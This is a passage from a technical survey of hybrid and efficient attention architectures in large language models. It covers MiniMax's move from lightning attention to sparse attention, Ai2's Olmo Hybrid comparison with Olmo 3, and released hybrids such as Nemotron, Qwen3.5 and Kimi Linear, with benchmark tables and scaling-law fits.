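| Search (XBench-ds) | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid's average is about two points lower, but several of the gaps are small given the number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so if each model attempted every task once, two equally good models would differ by at least 4.5 points about one time in six. If GAIA-103 has 103 questions, the gap there is two questions. The results at 128,000 tokens are therefore much stronger evidence than the agent scores.

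This ablation can't show that linear attention was worse than full attention, because a windowed layer has no direct access to anything beyond its window, whereas a linear layer keeps a compressed version of it. MiniMax already had evidence from *MiniMax-01* that sliding windows were a poor substitute for its linear layers. Among hybrids with a billion parameters, the version with lightning attention scored 95.7 at finding hidden sentences, while versions with windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens scored between 25.7 and 53.9. At 3 billion parameters, the lightning version scored 98.0 and none of the windowed versions scored above 57.9.

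The ablation also can't show how well a sliding-window hybrid would do if it were trained that way from the start. According to Sun, the conversion failed because the attention heads that find and copy earlier text form early in pretraining and hardly change in later training. The team considered keeping full attention in just those heads but couldn't reliably identify them all. If Sun is right, part of the loss came from the conversion rather than the windows. Sun pointed readers to gpt-oss, CWM and Gemma, open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google that use sliding windows.

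### Scholak's criticism

Torsten Scholak, whose team was building hybrids, published the critique *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) within days of M2's release. He accepted that full attention was the safer choice for a model of M2's size but objected to the common conclusion that efficient attention had failed. MiniMax had said only that efficient attention wasn't ready for production.

Scholak's strongest objection was that MiniMax had chosen the most compute-intensive kind of attention for a model whose main use produces very long texts. For a single long chain of reasoning, a model can think in chunks of about 8,000 tokens and delete older chunks, which limits the compute that full attention needs. M2 can't do this freely because it alternates between reasoning and using tools, and according to its instructions, deleting earlier reasoning harms performance. Its conversations therefore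 keep growing, and full attention takes more compute with every turn.

Scholak also argued that a laboratory doesn't need to find the important attention heads by hand. Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron used a search to decide which layers should keep full attention. The 4-billion-parameter version kept it in three of 36 layers, beat the transformer Qwen3-1.7B on standard benchmarks, and generated text 21 times as fast at 64,000 tokens. But it had more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, and the 2-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than that transformer. Scholak acknowledged that nobody had shown such results near M2's size. Amazon's later conversions, which chose layers by measurement, worked at 32 billion parameters but still did worse than an equally trained transformer on long texts.

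The day after the post, Kimi released Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion parameters and three linear layers for each full-attention layer. It matched or beat full attention on several reasoning tests. Scholak took these results as support, and they do weaken any general claim against linear hybrids. Kimi's linear layer corrects old entries in its memory and controls forgetting more finely than lightning attention, so MiniMax's bad experience may be partly due to its choice of an older linear layer.

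Scholak's critique incorrectly describes the failed conversion as one from full attention to lightning attention. Sun's account of that experiment is about sliding windows, so the error makes the evidence against linear attention look more direct than it was.

MiniMax doesn't appear to have answered Scholak directly. On November 4, LMSYS (2025), the group behind the serving program SGLang, published an article in which MiniMax's team restated its reasons. The ablation came out in May 2026 and didn't include a large-scale comparison between lightning and full attention.

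### M3 and sparse attention

By then MiniMax was preparing M3, which came out in 2026 with a context window of a million tokens, about five times M2's. It uses sparse attention, in which a small added component picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each token to attend to. MiniMax reported at launch that M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's compute per token at a million tokens, and that it reads prompts more than 9 times as fast and generates text more than 15 times as fast. VentureBeat gives the speedups over M2 as 9.7 and 15.6 times.

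The technical paper, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reports different figures, with measured speedups of 14.2 times for reading and 7.6 times for generation over full attention with the same number and size of heads. These don't contradict the comparison with M2, which also includes other changes between the two models. Attention compute per token fell by a factor of 28.4. Under the paper's compute formula, that factor can't exceed about 32 with these settings, because the selection step still compares every token with all earlier ones. The model also keeps the keys and values of all tokens, so it lacks the memory saving that linear attention offers.

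Better evidence was part of what had changed since M2. Lai and colleagues trained three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model, each on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout. Another used sparse attention after a short warm-up. The third used full attention for the first 2.6 trillion tokens, then sparse attention for the last 400 billion.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
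|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens, after further training | 72.0 | – | 72.1 |

Converting to sparse attention worked far better than converting to sliding windows. On RULER's two word-counting tasks at 128,000 tokens, the converted model lost 1.35 points on average, whereas the M2 hybrid had lost 18 on one of them. So continued pretraining alone does not explain the earlier failure. With sparse attention, a head can still attend to distant tokens if the selection step finds the right block, but a sliding window cuts them off. In a separate test on a 10-billion-parameter model, Lai and colleagues compared the two methods with the same number of attended tokens. The model predicted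 text from agent tasks less well with sliding windows throughout training.

The converted model still scored lower on a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments through 128,000 tokens (96.8 against 97.8) and on tasks that involve finding and ranking relevant documents (32.5 against 34.6). Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in long-context retrieval. The chain task is the closest published test of the multi-hop problem that Sun described. The loss on it was small, but following variables is much simpler than the reasoning that had revealed the lightning hybrid's weakness.

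Software was the other difference. Lai and colleagues kept softmax so that they could reuse as much existing software and hardware support as possible. Each token still has its own cache entries, which a server can reuse or delete. vLLM supported M3 on the day of its release, with prefix caching and speculative decoding, although vLLM's developers had to write new code.

MiniMax's history therefore supports both explanations for the transformer's persistence. The company moved away from a design it had already built, which suggests real doubts about quality, but its final choice also fitted best with software built for the transformer. A linear hybrid with a better layer might have satisfied MiniMax too, but the company has published no test of one at M2's size.

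### Parity on one test and not another

On MMLU, the lightning hybrid scored within 0.2 points of its softmax counterpart, the sliding-window hybrid within 0.1, and both sparse models within 0.2. A laboratory that relied on this test would have considered all of them equal to full attention, including one that lost 18 points on word extraction in long texts.

A harder long-text test would not have been enough either to reveal the weakness in multi-hop reasoning that led MiniMax to give up its lightning-attention design. RULER exposed the sliding-window hybrid's weakness at 128,000 tokens, though not at 32,000. But MiniMax-Text-01, which uses lightning layers, scored 94.7% on the full set of RULER tasks at 128,000 tokens, above the 91.7% of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 91.0% at a million. Each way of saving computation loses different information, so a benchmark that reveals one design's weakness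 may miss another's.

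## Olmo Hybrid: a controlled comparison with a transformer

MiniMax gave up its linear hybrid without publishing a comparison with an equally trained transformer. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) comes close to providing one for a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid whose design and training closely follow those of Ai2's transformer, Olmo 3 7B. The hybrid learned more from each training token than the transformer, but it lost part of its lead in post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The software for running the hybrid was also slow.

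### The delta rule with a forgetting factor

Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet layers. They combine the delta rule with a forgetting factor that, as in Mamba-2, fades the whole state. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, write the update as

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top\big)+\beta_t v_tk_t^\top$$

The key $k_t$ has length 1, and the layer computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. Rearranging the terms makes the order of operations easier to see:

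$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\big(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t\big)k_t^\top$$

The layer multiplies the old state by $\alpha_t$, looks up the new key in the scaled state, and subtracts the result from the new value. It then writes a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference to the state under that key. With $\alpha_t=1$, this is the older DeltaNet. As Wang and colleagues point out, the delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the retrieved value and the new value, so the layer in effect trains a small model as it processes the input.

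The state (5, 3) from the earlier example holds the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1). Suppose the text first changes the value under (1, 0) to 9, then changes topic and puts the value 7 under (0, 1). Let $\beta$ be 1 throughout, and suppose the gated layer sets $\alpha=1$ for the first step and $\alpha=0.1$ for the second.

| | Plain linear attention | Delta rule | Delta rule with forgetting |
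|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| After the first step | (14, 3) | (9, 3) | (9, 3) |
| After the second step | (14, 10) | (9, 7) | (0.9, 7) |

In the first step, the state returns 5 for the key, so the delta rule adds only the missing 4. Plain linear attention adds all 9 and gets 14. In the second step, the gated layer scales the state down to (0.9, 0.3), then adds the missing 6.7 under the new key. The forgetting factor can clear the whole state when the old content is no longer useful, while the delta rule alone clears only what overlaps with the current key. Kimi Delta Attention is similar but controls what it forgets more finely.

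Ai2 also doubled $\beta_t$ in the part of the update that erases old content, so the layer can reverse the content along a key as well as remove it. With the state (9, 7) and a key proportional to (1, −1), full erasure gives (8, 8), which loses the difference between the two values. Doubled erasure gives (7, 9), which swaps them. This lets the layer follow a program that exchanges the contents of two variables.

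### How similar the two models are

Ai2 replaced the sliding-window layers in Olmo 3's WWWF pattern with Gated DeltaNet layers, making the pattern RRRF. The experiment therefore compares two ways of saving computation in three quarters of the layers, and it doesn't show how the hybrid would do against a transformer with full attention in every layer.

A Gated DeltaNet layer has more parameters than an attention layer of the same width. To compensate, Merrill and colleagues reduced the hybrid's heads from 32 to 30, which left it with 7.0 billion parameters, compared with the transformer's 6.8 billion. In a speed test on 128 GPUs, the hybrid trained about 2.5% faster than the transformer, so reaching the same performance with fewer training tokens also takes less compute.

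The hybrid also had a smoother learning-rate schedule and an improved mix of training data, which Ai2 had developed for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues ran the hybrid on the older data mix as well and saw similar trends, but only near the beginning of training. In mid-training, a shorter stage after the main run, they doubled the batch size and merged two separately trained versions of the model, as they had for the larger Olmo 3. Any of these changes could account for part of the hybrid's lead.

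### Gains and losses by domain

The hybrid matched the transformer's web-text loss with 35% fewer tokens, its MMLU score with 49% fewer, and its scores on six other benchmarks with 19% to 58% fewer. The next table gives average scores by domain after the main training run on about 6 trillion tokens, and again after mid-training and further training on long texts.

| Domain | Olmo 3, main run | Hybrid, main run | Olmo 3, finished base model | Hybrid, finished base model |
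|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |

The finished hybrid leads throughout the table, with clear gains in multiple-choice exams but leads of half a point or less in mathematics and general question answering. Ai2 also used four tests that were not used in developing Olmo 3, so the transformer's recipe is less likely to have been fitted to them. The hybrid scored 4.5 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 1.2 points higher on BBH, but 0.9 points lower on a programming test and 0.2 lower on a mathematics test. Better training data could also raise exam scores, so the table is weaker evidence about architecture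 than it first appears.

Scores on the RULER long-text tasks depended heavily on how Ai2 extended the models to longer texts. One method, YaRN, rescales the signals that attention uses to track how far apart two tokens are. The other, DroPE, removes those signals after mid-training and continues training without them.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
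|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid's advantage is 6.0 points when both models use the same method and 14.1 points when the hybrid uses DroPE. Only the first figure isolates the effect of changing the layers. Merrill and colleagues expected DroPE to suit hybrids because recurrent layers keep track of order anyway. This is plausible, but they report no transformer trained with DroPE. Olmo 3 is a fairly weak baseline on long texts, since three quarters of its layers can't look back more than 4,096 tokens. MiniMax's experiments had already shown that window layers can perform much worse at such lengths.

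The hybrid's remaining attention layers are essential to its long-context performance. Falcon Mamba, the pure recurrent model from Abu Dhabi, has about as many parameters as Olmo Hybrid and was trained with almost the same compute. In Ai2's tests, it scored 4.7 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, against 86.4 for Olmo Hybrid. Differences in training data and recipe are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

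### What the scaling fits support

The two large models differ in several details, so experiments with small models provide better-controlled evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and an RRRF hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to a billion parameters, with identical data and optimiser settings. They measured each model's loss after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 measurements per design, and fitted the formula $L=E+A/N^\alpha+B/D^\beta$ to them.

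With all five constants free to vary, the uncertainty was too large to tell the designs apart. Fixing both exponents at 0.22 separates their data coefficients $B$, which are 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). The earlier estimate that the transformer needs $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$ times as many tokens assumes that $E$ and $A$ are equal, but in this fit $E$ is 1.569 for the transformer and 1.597 for the hybrid. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid's smaller $A$ and $B$ lower its loss by 0.029 nats and its larger $E$ raises it by 0.028, so the fit predicts a tie. The finished models' losses differed, at 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for the transformer. The intervals for $E$ overlap, and a small error in $E$ is enough to erase the projected advantage or double it.

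The widely quoted projection, in which the token saving grows from 1.3 times at a billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion, comes from the fit with free exponents. Merrill and colleagues calculated how many tokens each design needs to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in their small runs:

| Parameters | Tokens, transformer | Tokens, hybrid | Saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 777 billion | 587 billion | 1.32 | 0.67 to 4.02 |
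| 3 billion | 90 billion | 57 billion | 1.57 | 1.11 to 2.50 |
| 7 billion | 35 billion | 21 billion | 1.68 | 0.91 to 3.47 |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.89 | 0.71 to 5.81 |

A saving of 1 would mean no advantage, and of these four intervals, only the one for 3 billion parameters excludes it. The figure of 1.9 in the last row also applies to an unrealistic training run, in which a model of 70 billion parameters stops after a few billion tokens. Laboratories train models of that size on trillions of tokens.

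A fairer projection lets each design use its best model size for a given amount of compute. At $10^{22}$ operations, the predicted loss is 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer. Based on the transformer's fitted curve, it would need about 1.8 times as much compute to close this gap of 0.042 nats. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 nats in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 in the transformer's. At $10^{20}$ operations, within the range of the experiments, the interval excludes zero. The small runs therefore show an advantage for the hybrid at small scale, but the evidence for one at larger scale comes mainly from the single pair of 7-billion-parameter models.

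### Ranking the recurrent layers

The same experiments included models with Mamba-2. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo Hybrid's post-training, ranks the results from best to worst as the Gated DeltaNet hybrid, pure Gated DeltaNet, the transformer, the Mamba-2 hybrid and pure Mamba-2. The table gives prediction error on mathematics, code and question answering in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

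| Design | 190 million | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 0.891 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 0.921 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 0.941 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |

The Mamba-2 hybrid ranks low because of its result in the last column. It beat the transformer at every smaller size, and Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter hybrid, which also used Mamba-2, beat its transformer on standard tests. The ranking is also less certain because models in the same column differ somewhat in their true parameter counts. Gated DeltaNet's advantage over Mamba-2 is more convincing because it appears at every size, with and without attention.

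Pure Gated DeltaNet, which has no attention, has a lower average prediction error than a transformer. If that measure were what mattered to users, there would be a good case for replacing the transformer with it, and its absence from leading models would seem to be due to the transformer already being established.

### Which tokens benefit

Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) explains why the average is misleading. Ai2 gave Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same articles, books, scientific papers and code, and compared their losses token by token. The hybrid's loss was about 0.04 nats lower on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and about 0.02 nats lower on function words such as "the" and "of". It also did better where prediction depends on following what is going on, such as which person a pronoun refers to.

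The hybrid's lead almost vanished on closing brackets and on tokens that complete a phrase already present in the text, and it shrank as the repeated phrase got longer. Ai2 then compared a transformer, a hybrid and a pure recurrent model, each with a billion parameters. On meaningful words that weren't repeats, the hybrid and the pure recurrent model both beat the transformer. On repeats, the pure recurrent model fell behind both of the others. Arora and colleagues had found the same recall gap in earlier designs, and Gated DeltaNet had not removed it. The hybrid, with attention in a quarter of its layers, could copy about as well as the transformer and still predict new meaningful words better.

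### Does expressive power explain the gain?

Merrill and colleagues argue that hybrids learn faster because they can represent more kinds of computation. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow an unlimited series of swaps, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. A recurrent model can follow the swaps but can't look up an entry in an arbitrarily long list. They proved that a hybrid can do both in sequence. For example, it can track which of five variables holds a list position as the variables swap places, then read the list at that position.

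Small four-layer models behaved as the theory predicts. On the combined task with 128 swaps and a list of 128 bits, the hybrid scored 100%, the recurrent model 64% and the transformer 54% (guessing gives 50%). Without the doubled erasure, the hybrid's score fell to 57%.

But language models are rarely asked to track 128 swaps. To connect such tasks with ordinary text, Merrill and colleagues use a simplified theory in which language consists of many separate skills, some common and some rare. A model learns a skill after seeing enough examples of it. Suppose an architecture can't represent a fraction $\epsilon$ of the skills exactly, and needs $T'$ examples to approximate each of those instead of the usual $T$. If it eventually learns them as well as the others, then

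$$B\propto(1-\epsilon)\,T^{\beta}+\epsilon\,T'^{\,\beta}$$

A more expressive architecture has a smaller $\epsilon$ and therefore a smaller $B$, but the same exponent, which fits the pattern in the data. But the effect would have to be large to produce the observed 13% difference in $B$. If the transformer couldn't represent a tenth of all skills and the hybrid could represent all of them, the transformer would need nearly 50 times as many examples of each difficult skill.

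The most direct test of the theory went against it. Doubled erasure was essential in the swap tasks, so removing it should make language models learn less efficiently. At a billion parameters, the hybrid's prediction error was 0.669 with it and 0.667 without it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the possible conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other benefit. That benefit could be stability, since sudden jumps in the size of the training updates became more frequent during Olmo 3's training but stayed rare during the hybrid's.

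### How many attention layers to keep

Ai2 tried one, three and seven recurrent layers for each attention layer. At a billion parameters, the prediction errors were 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675, all lower than the transformer's 0.682. The ratio evidently matters less for average prediction than mixing the two kinds of layer at all. Spacing the attention layers evenly worked slightly better than concentrating them in the middle.

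The ratio of linear to attention layers matters more for recall. Wang and colleagues trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, using six kinds of linear layer and up to 24 linear layers for each attention layer. Average scores on short language tests hardly changed with the ratio. RULER scores rose from between 0.1 and 0.35 in models without attention layers to about the transformer's 0.42 when a quarter of the layers used attention, then levelled off. Wang and colleagues recommend three to six linear layers per attention layer, which shrinks the KV cache by a factor of four to seven.

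They also found that the best layer on its own doesn't always make the best hybrid. At the smaller size, Gated DeltaNet was the strongest pure design, but a hybrid with another layer, HGRN-2, had the highest average score. RetNet, whose state fades at a fixed rate like that of MiniMax's lightning attention, had almost no recall even in hybrids. This may not explain MiniMax's trouble, because MiniMax-Text-01 scored above 90% on RULER with lightning layers, and results from models of 1.3 billion parameters and texts of 4,096 tokens may not apply to a model with 456 billion parameters.

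A team at Meta reached a different recommendation. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, trained Mamba-2 hybrids with about a billion parameters on 60 billion tokens:

| Attention blocks to Mamba-2 blocks | Loss (nats) | Average accuracy on short tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2.750 | 52.0 |
| 1 to 1 | 2.725 | 54.0 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.733 | 54.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 2.735 | 53.3 |
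| 1 to 12 | 2.741 | 53.1 |
| Mamba-2 only | 2.758 | 52.3 |

An equal split between attention and Mamba-2 blocks gave the lowest loss, but Bae and colleagues recommend roughly five Mamba-2 blocks per attention block because more attention slows generation. Even a single attention block among 13 gave a better model than using only attention or only Mamba-2. These hybrids beat the transformer at the size where Ai2's Mamba-2 hybrid fell behind, which is another reason to treat the lower half of Ai2's ranking with caution.

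The position of the attention blocks mattered more than the exact ratio. Models that began with an attention block did worse than the pure designs. Bae and colleagues found that attention in the first layers spread its weight almost evenly over the whole text, and they suspect this interferes with Mamba's focus on nearby tokens. They also got better results by running half-sized attention and Mamba-2 components side by side within a layer. With two such layers and 11 Mamba-2 layers, the loss fell to 2.728 and accuracy rose to 54.7%.

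The studies disagree about the best ratio partly because they use different layers and weigh speed differently. Prediction quality varies so little around the best ratio that a laboratory can choose a ratio to fit its memory budget, as long as it tests recall separately.

### A post-training recipe made for transformers

Ai2 post-trained the hybrid with almost the same recipe as Olmo 3. The model first learned from long worked solutions, then from direct answers without written reasoning. In the last stage, direct preference optimization, it learned to favor the better of two answers. The table compares the two models after the first and last stages. Mathematics scores fall for both because the final models answer without reasoning at length.

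| Test | Olmo 3, first stage | Hybrid, first stage | Olmo 3, last stage | Hybrid, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH | 84.1 | 84.6 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 20.4 | 10.2 |
| Quality of chat answers (AlpacaEval) | 43.9 | 49.0 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

The hybrid kept its advantage in knowledge but fell behind the transformer in extended reasoning. Most of that gap appeared during preference training, the last stage. Just before this stage, both models solved 6.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. Preference training then raised the transformer's score by 16.8 points and the hybrid's by only 3.4.

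Lambert's best guess in Interconnects is that the hybrid learns differently from the training data, much of which was written by stronger models. Data that suits one base model may not suit another. Later conversion experiments by Raje and colleagues give this some support, since their hybrids learned to reason much better from their own output than from existing texts. But the architecture may not be the only cause, because Ai2 had also added tool-use examples to the first stage and extended the two models to long texts in different ways. Merrill and colleagues didn't examine whether changing the architecture affected the model's behavior on safety tests.

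If better data closes the gap, the hybrid trailed because years of post-training work had gone into recipes for transformers. If it doesn't, the hybrid has a weakness in long reasoning like the one MiniMax reported. Ai2's results are consistent with both explanations, so a laboratory considering a switch in early 2026 had to allow for either.

### Slow software and later improvements

Reinforcement learning, the next step in Ai2's recipe, took more compute for the hybrid than for Olmo 3, according to Interconnects. The hybrid should have had the advantage, because its smaller cache leaves room to generate more answers at once and Olmo 3 lacks the memory savings of grouped-query attention.

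The cause was numerical. vLLM normally compiles a model into faster code that rounds some results slightly differently. Merrill and colleagues think these differences accumulate in the recurrent state, which fits Sun's view that linear attention is more sensitive to low precision. Compilation sharply lowered the hybrid's test scores, and turning it off restored them but slowed generation. On texts of 32,000 tokens, the uncompiled hybrid produced 654 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, compared with 1,499 for the compiled hybrid and 1,247 for Olmo 3, so it needed about 1.9 times as much GPU time as the transformer.

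Storing the state at 32-bit precision soon made it possible to turn compilation back on with similar scores. Merrill and colleagues also report that later changes to vLLM recovered much of the speed lost in the uncompiled mode. In a second set of their measurements, probably made after those changes, the uncompiled hybrid runs at 1,066 tokens a second at 32,000 tokens and needs only 17% more GPU time than Olmo 3. With compilation, it runs at 1,422 tokens a second and needs 12% less GPU time than Olmo 3.

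Their own cost estimate is more favorable to the hybrid, with 58,900 GPU-hours for the uncompiled version and 73,800 for Olmo 3 at this length. The estimate probably overstates the saving, because it counts eight machines for the hybrid and 12 for the transformer, while the generation times behind it correspond to 16 machines in every case.

When Olmo Hybrid was released in March 2026, Lambert expected open-source tools to need another three to six months to handle Gated DeltaNet models well. Improving the tools would help more than one laboratory, because Qwen3.5 uses the same kind of layer. Ai2 continued to use hybrids for its later Olmicro models.

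## Hybrids in released models: Nemotron, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3

Ai2 built its hybrid for research, but several companies had already put hybrids into products. The first to do so mainly wanted to process long texts faster. Alibaba and Moonshot later reported better quality as well, and each released a smaller hybrid before building a flagship model on the same design.

### Early hybrids and their speed

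AI21 Labs released Jamba in March 2024, with seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. AI21 wanted a model that could process long texts on a single GPU. Jamba's cache for 256,000 tokens takes 4 GB, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, an open transformer of similar size. AI21 had tried a small pure Mamba model, but it often failed to follow the answer format in its prompt, and adding attention layers fixed this. Nvidia later saw a similar weakness in its pure Mamba models, which struggled to match multiple-choice answers with their letters.

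Nvidia adopted the hybrid design for its Nemotron-H models in 2025, after a hybrid did best in its own comparison of 8-billion-parameter models. It wanted to make long outputs cheaper, since reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they reply. IBM released Granite 4.0 for businesses in October 2025 and promoted its hybrid design as a way to run models on cheaper GPUs.

| Model | Mamba layers per attention layer | Gain reported by the maker |
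|---|---|---|
| Jamba | 7 | 3 times Mixtral's throughput at 128,000 tokens |
| Nemotron-H | About 5 to 6 | Up to 3 times the throughput of similar-sized transformers with 65,536-token inputs |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | About 4 | 3.3 times the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 8,000 tokens in and 16,000 out |
| Granite 4.0 | 9 | Over 70% less memory for long inputs and several sessions at once |

Each figure compares finished models that differ in more than their attention layers. The larger Nemotron-H models had 47 and 56 billion parameters, while the models they were compared with had 70 billion or more, so some of the speedup came from Nemotron-H's smaller size. The Nemotron 3 Nano comparison is fairer, because both models have about 30 billion parameters and use about 3 billion for each token.

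AI21 kept the design when it scaled Jamba up to 398 billion parameters, and Nvidia kept it throughout Nemotron 3. IBM was more cautious and released an ordinary transformer alongside its Granite 4.0 hybrids, for customers whose software didn't support hybrids well. Its Granite 4.1 language models of 2026 are all ordinary transformers, so the hybrids' memory saving evidently wasn't enough to keep IBM using them. IBM reported that the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model matched or beat the largest Granite 4.0 hybrid, which had 32 billion parameters. The two generations also differed in their training, so this doesn't show that the Mamba layers hurt the hybrid's performance.

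### Alibaba's route to Qwen3.5

Alibaba tried the design in September 2025 with Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The company reported that the model needed less than a tenth of the training compute of the older Qwen3-32B and had more than ten times the throughput on texts longer than 32,000 tokens.

Most of the training saving probably came from using fewer parameters per token, not from the recurrent layers. Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters for each token, while Qwen3-Next uses only 3 billion, which cuts the arithmetic per token about tenfold. Alibaba's experiments comparing layer types are more relevant to hybrids. It reported that the three-to-one mixture beat either kind of layer alone, and that Gated DeltaNet learned from context better than sliding windows or Mamba-2.

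Five months later, Alibaba used the same three-to-one pattern in Qwen3.5. It reported that the 397-billion-parameter model generated text 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-235B-A22B, an earlier transformer, at 32,000 tokens and 7.2 times as fast at 256,000. Qwen3.5 uses fewer parameters per token (17 billion, down from 22 billion), but this explains only a small part of the difference. The advantage doubled at the longer length, which suggests that it comes largely from the smaller cache. Alibaba kept the pattern in Qwen3.6.

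### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot published the most detailed comparison with full attention before it committed. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a version of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over forgetting. In the notation used earlier, its update is

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\big(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top\big)+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$$

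In this layer, the forgetting factor $\alpha_t$ has a separate number for each channel (each entry of the key), whereas Gated DeltaNet uses a single number per head. The layer computes these numbers from the current token. Each head has 128 channels, so it can forget at 128 different rates.

Suppose a state holds the values (9, 3, 4), and the layer has to keep the 9, forget the 3 and replace the 4 with 7. The new value comes with the key (0, 0, 1), and $\beta_t$ is 1.

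| Update | Forgetting factors | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule alone | None | (9, 3, 7) |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.1 for all channels | (0.9, 0.3, 7) |
| KDA | 1, 0.1 and 1 | (9, 0.3, 7) |

The delta rule alone can't clear the 3, because the new key doesn't overlap with it. Gated DeltaNet can clear it only by fading the 9 as well. KDA first fades the state to (9, 0.3, 4), then looks up the new key, finds 4 and adds the missing 3. In a real model, a fact is usually spread over many channels, so the separation is less clean.

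Channels that forget at different rates also carry information about how long ago a token appeared. A channel that keeps half its content at each token has lost 99.9% of it after ten tokens, while one that keeps 99.9% still has 37% after a thousand. Zhang and colleagues therefore relied on the KDA layers to encode word order and removed the position signals from the full-attention layers.

Unlike RWKV-7, KDA uses the same key to erase and to write. This restriction removes several matrix multiplications and makes KDA about twice as fast as the general form of the update.

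### The Kimi Linear trial

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with the same recipe, each on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. One had full attention in every layer. The other two were hybrids with three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer. One hybrid used Gated DeltaNet in its recurrent layers, and the other, called Kimi Linear, used KDA. The full-attention layers in all three models used multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by compressing the stored keys and values, so the hybrids were compared with a model whose attention was already efficient.

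| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| BBH | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| Short programs (EvalPlus) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Long documents (LongBench v2) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Questions that combine several documents (Frames) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
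| Eight long-text tests, average | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

In the report's table, Kimi Linear tied on MATH and trailed full attention on LongBench v2 and Frames, contrary to the abstract's claim that it won by a sizeable margin on every task. The Frames result is notable because MiniMax's and Nvidia's hybrids also had trouble with multi-hop questions like these. But the gap on Frames is less than two points, and Kimi Linear had the higher average on both short and long texts.

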